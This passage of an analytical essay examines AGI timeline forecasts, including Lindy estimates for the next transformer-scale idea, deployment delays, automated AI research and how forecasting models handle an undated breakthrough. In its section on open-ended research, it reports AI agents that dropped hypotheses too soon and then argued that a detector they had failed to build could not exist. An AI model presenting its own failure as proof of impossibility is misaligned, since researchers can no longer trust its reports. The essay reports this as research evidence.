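Gott's method has a good record in forecasting how long things last. He applied it to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. Forty-two had closed by 2016, all within his 95 percent ranges. Of the 313 world leaders in power at the time of the paper, 94 percent left office within their 95 percent ranges.

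Ord explains why this is weaker evidence than it looks. If a forecaster makes a Lindy estimate in every year of something's life, half of the estimates will be too low and half too high, whatever the true pattern of lifespans. This is true even for human lives, where the rule is plainly bad because it gives a ten-year-old ten more years and a ninety-year-old ninety more.

The gap between 1967 and 2010 shows the same thing for inventions. In 1977 the rule would have predicted the next landmark in ten years, but it took 33. In 2005 it would have predicted another 38 years, but it took five. The errors offset each other, but either forecast would have badly misled someone who had to make a decision that year. Carlton Caves similarly concluded in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that Gott's method contains some truth but lacks the universal predictive power Gott claimed for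 it.

According to Ord, the current age is a good guide only when a forecaster knows almost nothing else, and people know a good deal about AI research. It has more money and staff than ever, which suggests a shorter wait, but the wait could also be longer because Google, OpenAI and many universities have looked hard for something better than the transformer since 2017. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* adds that the rule treats trials as independent, although better technology should make each attempt more likely to succeed than the last. The Lindy estimate is a reasonable starting point, but one that can be improved with what is known about AI research.

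### The next big idea may be the wrong one

The next transformer-sized idea may not supply what AI still needs to reach AGI, even if we could forecast its arrival perfectly. It could make training thirty times cheaper without helping models learn after release. Suppose only one big idea in three is of the right kind. The chance of getting one of that kind within t years is then (t/3)/(T + t/3). The 25 percent date moves from three years to nine, and the median from nine to 27.

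AGI may also need more than one such idea. Demis Hassabis has spoken of one or two. Under the same assumptions as the Lindy formula, the chance of two arrivals within t years is the square of the chance of one, so two ideas as important as the transformer have a 6 percent chance of both arriving within three years and a 25 percent chance within nine. The median wait for both is about 22 years. A critic who thinks a modest new component would be enough should use a longer list, which will give shorter waits.

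These adjustments weaken Alexander's figure of 25 percent within three to five years, but his argument still holds. It requires only that the chance be too large to ignore, and most of the variants above still leave a chance of several percent or more within five years. Critics of scaling have mostly argued about whether AI needs a paradigm shift, rather than when one will come. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Alexander, Marcus answered "Probably so", but that answer does not imply any view on how soon the shift will come.

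### From publication to use

A new idea takes time to have much effect. Alexander notes that ChatGPT, which he calls the first commercially successful product built on the transformer, came five years after the transformer itself. He argues that the next delay will be much shorter, because most of those five years were spent scaling up and the large computers needed for that now exist.

| Idea | Published | Early use in a product | Wide effect |
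|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | Reading bank cheques, mid-1990s | Image recognition, from 2012 |
| LSTM | 1997 | Google's voice search, 2015 | Google Translate, 2016 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google Search, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | OpenAI's o1, on the day of the announcement | DeepSeek's open model R1, four months later |

Backpropagation had the longest delay. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in a 1986 paper that it could train networks to form useful internal features. It didn't beat other methods on most tasks until about 2012, 26 years after that paper, because computers were too slow and datasets too small. A similar lack of computing power and data delayed the LSTM for 18 years.

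The transformer reached a major commercial product in less than Alexander's five years. Google Search was using one to interpret queries in October 2019, little more than two years after the transformer was published.

The four-month figure for reasoning models is instead the time that DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, took after the release of OpenAI's o1 preview to publish a comparable model and explain how it had trained it. DeepSeek already knew that the approach worked, so it didn't have to spend effort on others that didn't. OpenAI announced o1 and released the preview at the same time, so outsiders saw no delay, although the company had been working on the method in private. Counting from the published work on step-by-step prompting in January 2022, the delay until o1 was two years and eight months.

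The delays in the table shrink from decades at the top to months at the bottom, partly because the table includes only ideas that have already mattered. An idea from 2017 cannot yet have taken 26 years to matter. Ideas from the same period that will need two decades are missing because nobody knows which they are. A fair comparison would follow every promising idea from a given year, including those that have not mattered yet.

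### Whether existing data centres will shorten the next delay

Compute alone still makes a strong case for a shorter delay, because a developer with a promising new method would not have to wait for anyone to build a large enough computer. In 2017, Google's researchers trained the larger of their original transformers with about 2×10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about a million times as much, and nobody in 2017 owned a computer that could have done it in a reasonable time. Today, 200,000 chips of the H100's generation, the number xAI used for Grok 4, could repeat the GPT-4 run in about six days, even at 20 percent of their peak speed.

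A team could not sensibly jump from a small trial to a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, because it would have to find settings that work at each size and check that the new idea's advantage holds. If it raised compute tenfold at a time, going from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP would take six rounds, or a year at two months a round. It would also need to obtain the chips, most of which are already in use serving customers or training the next language model.

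Some new ideas could reuse more of the existing equipment than others. Today's AI chips are designed to multiply large matrices, so a new method that mostly does that could use them immediately. The transformer displaced the LSTM partly because it processes all the words of a training text at once, while an LSTM processes them in sequence and leaves most of the chip idle. Engineers have since written software for the transformer's pattern of calculation, such as FlashAttention in 2022, and the start-up Etched has announced a chip that can run only transformers. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that researchers often drop good ideas because the ideas run badly on the available machines.

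Suppose a new method reached only 2 percent of a chip's peak speed, where transformers reach 20 percent. It would get a tenth as much useful computing from the world's data centres. That tenfold gap equals less than two years' growth in the largest training runs, which grow fourfold a year. Better software could recover some of the lost speed. New chips would take longer, though Google designed and deployed its first AI chip in 15 months. A mismatch of this size would delay a developer by a year or two, far less than the lack of computers delayed backpropagation. A method that needed analog memory or some other immature technology would face a much longer delay, closer to that of extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

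Alexander goes further and expects only "a few months of confusion" if scaling stops working, while laboratories try out the proposals they already have. R1 is the nearest precedent for such speed, but DeepSeek was following a competitor that had already shown the approach could work. A laboratory choosing among a dozen untested proposals would lack that evidence, and its small trials might give misleading results.

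A delay of one to three years seems more likely for a method that runs on ordinary chips. Such a delay has little effect on a nine-year forecast but a large effect on a three-year one. If AGI needs another advance as important as the transformer, and putting it to full use takes two years, the idea has to arrive within the next year to produce AGI within three. The Lindy formula gives that a 10 percent chance, compared with 25 percent if there were no delay.

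## Whether AI systems will find the next breakthrough sooner

Applied to researcher-years, the Lindy rule gives a median wait of 4.5 years for another advance as important as the transformer. The wait would fall to about 2.5 years if AI systems doubled the useful work done each year from now on, and to about seven months if they multiplied it by ten. Both shorter estimates assume that AI systems add the kind of work that produces new ideas. If the systems mainly write code and tune existing methods, those methods will improve faster, but the search for a replacement will continue at much the same pace.

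### How research could speed itself up

The returns to research effort, r, measure how much more efficient AI software becomes as researchers put in more work. If doubling all the work done so far doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider a future in which AI systems can do all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. But each improvement takes more work than the last, because researchers find the easier ideas first.

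The two effects balance at r = 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes twice as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. At r = 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work as the last, so progress speeds up. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much, so progress slows down.

| Returns to research effort | First doubling | Second | Third |
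|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would take 41 months in total. Efficiency cannot become infinite, so the process must eventually slow. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore also model how far software is from its limits.

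Eth and Davidson conclude from past data that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate. Ho's review for Epoch AI found published estimates both above and below 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have tripled each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. With Ho's estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

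Ho warns that such figures may be far too high. Much of the past gain in efficiency came from training a few good designs with more compute, but the figures are calculated as if all of it came from research effort. With a fixed number of chips, that part of the gain would disappear.

### What the laboratories report

The most striking claims about automated research come from the companies that sell the systems. In September 2026, Anthropic said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set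 the priorities. Neither claim measures discoveries, so Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's work without finding any new methods.

Measures of output also rise faster than measures of productivity. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

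One reason for the difference is that people still have to check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. If AI did 80 percent of a job instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the job would get done only five times as fast.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model from October 2026, assumes a similar limit on research as a whole. It treats research tasks as complements, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for doing too little of another. In the model, better technology lets each chip do more AI research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. While that share stays the same, running more copies of an AI researcher eventually adds very little. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training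 and experiments.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that its researchers find the systems useful, and it is somewhat better evidence than a survey answer because the company gave up other uses of those chips. But OpenAI did not disclose the share itself, which may have started close to zero.

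Companies have also begun to measure research judgement. Anthropic compared decisions made by Claude and by human researchers during AI research. In April 2026, its model Mythos Preview did better than the people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests good judgement about individual decisions, but a research project also depends on choosing which question to pursue and when to abandon an approach.

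### An outside test of open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

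The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier work, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the researchers' eleven collaborators had instead expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas, but gave them up too soon. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that the detector it had failed to build could not exist. One author, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

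AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults, and each system's own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. The systems responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

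Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They could not test Anthropic's stronger model Fable 5 fairly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its research abilities, and OpenAI released Astra only after they had published. But the agents failed in similar ways across both projects and both models, and the AI reviewers also found many of these failures.

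Giving up after a weak test is especially harmful in a search for a breakthrough, because small trials understate the benefits of methods whose advantage grows with scale. Ho notes that reasoning training would probably have looked like a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. An agent that rejects its most ambitious idea after one small experiment would tend to miss such methods, no matter how many experiments it ran.

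### What AI systems have discovered so far

AI systems have made discoveries in mathematics. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 took a few hours and about thirty attempts to solve a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. Genewein and colleagues also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from an OpenAI system, many of which a computer can check line by line.

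These results show that language models can connect distant ideas in useful ways. They are weaker evidence about AI research, because a correct proof needs no further test, while a new learning method has to be tested by training models with it, and the result may change with scale.

Automated search for better learning methods is older than today's AI agents. Most of the best-known cases come from Google and its laboratory DeepMind. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite the training time saved by AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to code and an automatic test selects the best ones.

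| Result | What the search changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Swish, 2017 | The formula each artificial neuron applies to its input | Under one percentage point on image recognition |
| Primer, 2021 | Parts of the transformer | Four times less training compute for a language model with 500 million parameters |
| Lion, 2023 | The rule for adjusting parameters | Up to five times less compute for image models, little or none for language models |
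| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Code for multiplying matrices | 1 percent less training time for a language model |
| DiscoRL, 2025 | The learning rule in reinforcement learning | Better scores than hand-designed rules on Atari games |

AlphaEvolve made a known calculation run faster. The other four changed how a network computes or learns, so machines have already found new components, but people chose which part to improve and what counted as success. DiscoRL comes closest to a new learning method because it trained many agents to find out which learning rule worked best, though it still used ordinary neural networks and backpropagation.

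The largest gains also need independent tests. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Kaddour and colleagues trained language models with Lion on a fixed compute budget and found that its advantage disappeared against a properly tuned baseline. Swish has lasted better, and many of today's transformers use it as part of SwiGLU, a small refinement.

Kirgis and colleagues list several more recent projects in which AI agents beat human results, including one on training a small language model faster. Each had a fixed score that a program could calculate after every attempt. None produced a gain close to the transformer's. Jeannot calls AI's ability to produce a paradigm shift unproven, which seems right. However, agents have had only a year or two to try, and human researchers have not produced a comparable advance since 2017 either.

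### Whether more researchers help without more chips

A laboratory could run a million capable AI researchers and still lack the chips to test their ideas. Whether this shortage would stop progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies use σ percent more compute per worker. More of one input can make up for a shortage of the other if σ is above 1, but the scarcer input limits the total if σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equally important, unlimited labour without more compute would only double the research effort.

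Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two models. When they counted compute itself as the input, σ was 2.58, so more thinking could largely replace compute. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

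The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive. The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second result.

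Compute can also limit what an idea is worth after someone has found it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute. Real methods are not this rigid, but the formula shows how automated researchers could produce many good ideas with little immediate effect.

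Eth and Davidson reply in a summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. Each round of progress could therefore speed up the next round of testing. This helps if researchers need a model of a certain ability for a test, because such a model then takes less compute to train, but not if they need to test at the full compute of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make research compute and training compute more productive by the same proportion, which leaves the number of full-scale experiments unchanged.

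AI researchers might need fewer such experiments if they were good at predicting large-scale results from small ones. If tests at a thousandth of full scale were reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many. Laboratories may already have enough compute to test an idea like the transformer. The 200,000 chips xAI used for Grok 4, running at 20 percent of peak speed, could train about 270 models a day with 1.3×10²² FLOP each. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer has a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM at that scale, which would be hard to overlook. A shortage of experiments matters more for methods like reasoning training, which only work on models that are already capable.

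Forethought argues that scale dependence could make an acceleration more likely. If each increase in compute makes a new set of ideas worthwhile, past progress on smaller computers is weak evidence of how many ideas remain. AI researchers with access to 10³² FLOP runs might find methods that would bring no benefit at today's 10²⁷. This weakens the case for extending past trends in either direction, but it gives no reason to expect that the new set will be large. Someone would also have to build the bigger computers first.

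Ho suggests that AI researchers might get around the limit by improving data, for example by designing better environments for reinforcement learning. They might also find methods that bring large gains without more training compute. He suspects such methods are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found more of them already. He now considers an explosion in software progress less likely than he did before he studied scale dependence, but he does not rule it out.

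If better AI systems earn more revenue, companies can also buy more chips for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their broader model, but expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI systems already speed up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition has three factors:

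r × (research gain per capability point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.72) adds about 6.5 points. If r is 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

The actual gain appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening.

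That conclusion depends heavily on r. If r is 2.1, as Ho's figure for efficiency implies, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would exceed it. But if productivity only doubled, as the most optimistic answers in METR's survey suggest, the gain was about 4 percent a point, which is below both thresholds. Even these figures may overstate the systems' contribution, because faster engineering raises total research output by less when experiments also need compute. The evidence narrowly favours Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion.

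Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Suppose half the compute in a training run goes to calculations that AI agents can make more efficient, and the other half depends on a design they cannot improve. Even if the agents eliminated the first half, the run would still need half as much compute as before, a one-time doubling of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary speedup like this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

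AI research could therefore accelerate for a while without bringing a successor to the transformer much closer. But the two kinds of work may not stay separate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores might come across a method that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its parameters after release.

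## How forecasting models allow for an undated breakthrough

Anyone who publishes a date for AGI has to account for the possibility that it needs an invention nobody has made yet. Some forecasters calculate the average rate of past inventions and assume it will continue. Others reserve some probability for their whole method being wrong, or manually widen the range of dates their model produces. These choices often move the median date by only a year or two, but they can move the late dates by decades.

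### Invention as a steady fall in cost

In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used biology to estimate how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a system that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A human brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and adulthood, and all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹. She gave most of the weight to anchors between these two, which assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and differ in how much training it would need.

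If R is the requirement in 2020 and better algorithms halve it every h years, then after t years it is

R × 2^(−t/h)

The forecast date is when the largest training run someone would pay for reaches this falling requirement. Cotra set the halving time h at roughly two to three years, so the requirement falls by a factor of 10 to 32 per decade. This steady fall is the forecast's only allowance for invention. The formula is the same whether the fall comes from a hundred refinements or a single breakthrough like the transformer, and it has no term for a decade without discoveries.

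Cotra gave six anchors a combined weight of 90 percent and kept about 10 percent for the possibility that none of them was enough. That 10 percent is her explicit allowance for a missing breakthrough. It has no date, so its only effect is to cap the cumulative probability at 90 percent.

Her median was around 2050. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than she assumed, and Sarma and colleagues report that similar models with newer data give central estimates around 2030. They also warn that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the forecast by decades, and that nobody has demonstrated the assumed link between a brain's worth of compute and AGI.

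The method also measures every advance by the compute it saves. That works for an idea that cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten. But if current methods could never produce some ability, such as learning for years on the job, no amount of extra compute could replace the idea that did. Cotra's curves cannot represent such an idea, so only the undated 10 percent covers it.

### Extending the line of task lengths

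METR's time horizons are based on tests of AI systems, so they don't depend on comparisons with brains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated the seven-month doubling time. If that trend held and applied to real work, AI would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long software tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2030, with 80 percent confidence. On the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, this could happen as soon as early 2027.

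*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's update to the measurements, gives doubling times that depend heavily on where the trend line starts. The table applies these doubling times to the roughly 12-hour horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

| Trend line starts in | Doubling time | Month-long tasks (167 hours) | Year-long tasks (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
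| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a fifth, so the fastest rate is probably slightly too high.

Extending one of these lines means assuming that future inventions will raise the horizon as quickly as past ones did. The 2019 line covers several changes of method, including training on human feedback and reasoning training, while the 2024 line may mostly reflect a single change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, suspects that the trend sped up because companies began to scale reinforcement learning, and that it will slow again as reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget. If he is right, keeping up the 89-day doubling would require a new source of similarly large gains. The forum post *METR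 time horizons now 10x/year* plots this possible slowdown as a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

A plateau would be very hard to see in advance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. If the horizon were following such a curve towards a ceiling ten times its present level, it would now be only about 10 percent below the exponential line, a smaller gap than the error METR corrected in March. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours, a ceiling at 160 hours, about a month of work, could therefore go unnoticed.

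That is also roughly the longest horizon METR can measure. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks cost more to build, and METR has to pay skilled people to attempt them. Its tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, the agents did substantially worse.

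The average can also hide a missing ability. GPT-5 had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model could extend its horizon by doing more of what it already does well while a group of tasks stayed out of reach. If those tasks needed a new method, the rising trend would not show this.

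### Simulating the research

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues simulate how AI research might speed up or slow down. Their first milestone is the automated coder, a system that can do all of an AI company's programming. They extend METR's line to a horizon they think this requires, then adjust the path because compute and staff may grow more slowly, AI systems may speed up research, and each doubling of the horizon may come sooner than the last. They run many simulations with different values for these uncertain quantities. Some values come from data, and they call the rest "intuitive guesses".

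None of the adjustments the forecasters describe represents a method that someone still has to invent. They allow for that possibility outside the simulation. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. He then moved the median less than two years later, to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile 23 years later, to 2085, mainly because of unknown faults in the model and possible shortages of data.

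Kokotajlo kept his median and widened the range in both directions, leaving a 6 percent chance that there is still no AGI in 2050. He is unconvinced by most alleged limits of deep learning, but he takes two seriously: the lack of continual learning and the amount of data models need. He doubts that either has to be solved before AI can automate AI research. Companies could pool the experience of all their deployed agents and update the models often. He expects the paradigm shifts to come soon after research speeds up.

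His forecast therefore places the breakthrough after the automated coder, when AI systems would do much of the searching. If they searched well, a missing idea would cause little delay. If they dropped promising ideas after one weak test, as the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues did, companies could have an automated coder for years without finding the idea. In that case, his date for AGI could be far too early even if his date for the coder was right.

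The assumed shape of the trend affects Kokotajlo's median forecast more than the missing methods do. He prefers a curve that bends upwards because he thinks AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. With a plain exponential and his other settings unchanged, the automated coder arrives five years later, in 2034. If the doubling time is also set to four months, it arrives in 2030.

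The late dates are poorly supported. In a footnote, the forecasters suggest as a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has, and they add that they would not confidently extend this one for thirty years. METR's series begins in 2019, so the rule supports an extension to about 2033. The simulations nevertheless run into the 2050s and beyond, so the late percentiles, which depend most on a missing invention, come from the years in which the forecasters trust the trend least.

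### What changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at 80 percent reliability, from three years of work to one. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

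Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, and now averages the three with weights that each forecaster chooses. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trust most, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, its doubling time at 5 months and the level for an automated coder at 20, so the wait is

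5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would lengthen it to 44 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement helps guard against errors in a single measure, such as a badly chosen horizon. It is much weaker evidence that no breakthrough is needed, because task lengths, uplift and revenue all measure the success of the same language models. If those models stopped improving, all three trends would probably slow at the same time.

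Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the combined model too confident. It gave a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He reduced these to 60 and 80 percent, which roughly doubled the chance of one arriving after 2034. The forecasters now state that their dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without government action to slow it.

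A delay would probably make the forecast both later and less certain. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly in later years, so progress delayed until then is spread over a longer period.

### A breakthrough that helps and one that is needed

Kokotajlo has also asked whether forecasters should give new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend. Suppose, for example, that the horizon is 16 hours and doubles every seven months. Passing 2,000 hours, about a year of work, then takes seven doublings, or 49 months. If there is also a 20 percent chance each year that a new method halves the doubling time, the median wait falls to 43 months, while the longest possible wait is still 49. There is a 10 percent chance that the wait is 27 months or less.

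If existing methods would eventually reach the goal on their own, a breakthrough can only bring the date forward, but if they would stall, doubt about the breakthrough pushes the date back, potentially by decades. Readers therefore can't tell whether new paradigms make a forecast earlier or later if the forecaster says only that she has "included new paradigms".

Some forecasters explicitly leave large breakthroughs out of their models. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that automated research would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 percent for at least ten years. They conclude that progress averaged over a year will not be more than 30 times faster "absent a major paradigm shift". Readers have to estimate the chance of such a shift themselves.

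### Scenarios without a date

Official reports tend to avoid giving a single date. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. Progress could accelerate if, for example, AI systems speed up AI research. The report draws on research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose scenarios for progress to 2030 range from a stall to an acceleration.

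A range like this covers a missing breakthrough without an estimate of when it will come. But without probabilities, a minister must guess whether a plateau is about as likely as an acceleration or ten times less likely before deciding how much to spend on preparing for each. The 2030 horizon also cuts off the part of the distribution that a needed breakthrough affects most. A five-year pause followed by success in 2036 would count as a plateau, and so would a permanent failure of deep learning.

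Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for plausible, serious AI scenarios without first agreeing on how likely they are, as defence planners do for a crisis over Taiwan. They recommend reassessing plans when certain observable events occur. Planners would need to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems could complete several-week software projects on their own, or substantially automated more than half of AI research.

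Triggers suit an undated discovery because a planner can respond to the discovery without having predicted it, but they work only if someone can observe them. METR's measurements become unreliable at 16 hours, far short of a project of several weeks, and the companies mostly judge for themselves how automated their research is. Both triggers also detect only fast progress. To find out whether AI was stuck, a planner would need a different trigger, such as a year in which the largest training runs grew several times larger while scores on new, unfamiliar tests barely moved.

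### A worked mixture

A forecaster can also give a needed breakthrough its own place in the calculation. The numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that existing methods are enough, in which case they reach the goal in exactly five years. Otherwise the goal needs a new idea as important as the transformer. The wait for it follows the Lindy formula with nine years already elapsed, and putting it to use takes two more years. If p is the chance that existing methods are enough, the chance of success by year t, from year 5 onwards, is

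p + (1 − p) × (t − 2) / (t + 7)

By year 5, the new idea has had three years to arrive, and the chance that it has arrived is 25 percent. The total probability is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 63 percent. The table shows the results for other values of p.

| Chance that existing methods are enough | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 50 | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
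| 80% | 85% | 89% | 93% | 97% | 5 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 63% | 74% | 83% | 92% | 5 years | 38 years |
| 20% | 40% | 58% | 73% | 87% | 7 years | 65 years |
| 0% | 25% | 47% | 67% | 84% | 11 years | 83 years |

The median stays at five years as long as p is at least one in three. So someone 80 percent confident in existing methods and someone 40 percent confident would publish the same median, although they disagree about whether those methods are enough. Their 90 percent dates would be 11 and 47 years away, respectively.

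The median would be less rigid if existing methods could succeed at any time between years 2 and 8, with equal probability, instead of in exactly five years. If existing methods are certain to be enough, the median is still 5 years and the 90 percent date is a little over 7. If there is an even chance that a new idea is needed, the median rises to about 6 years and the 90 percent date to 38. Doubt about the method therefore still delays the 90 percent date much more than the median.

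The length of that tail depends on how the forecaster models the arrival of ideas. In the original example with p at 50 percent, the 90 percent date is 38 years away. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years shortens that to about 14 years, while Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of one in ten lengthens it to 74. The median is five years in all three cases.

The forecast can also change abruptly. If year 5 passes without success, then under the model's assumptions existing methods have failed and success depends on the new idea. The median wait is then 12 more years. A forecaster who said "five years" in 2026 could say "twelve more years" in 2031 without having changed her model. In practice the change would be more gradual, because a missed date is only partial evidence that the method has failed. The remaining wait could still grow over time.

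### Counting a breakthrough twice

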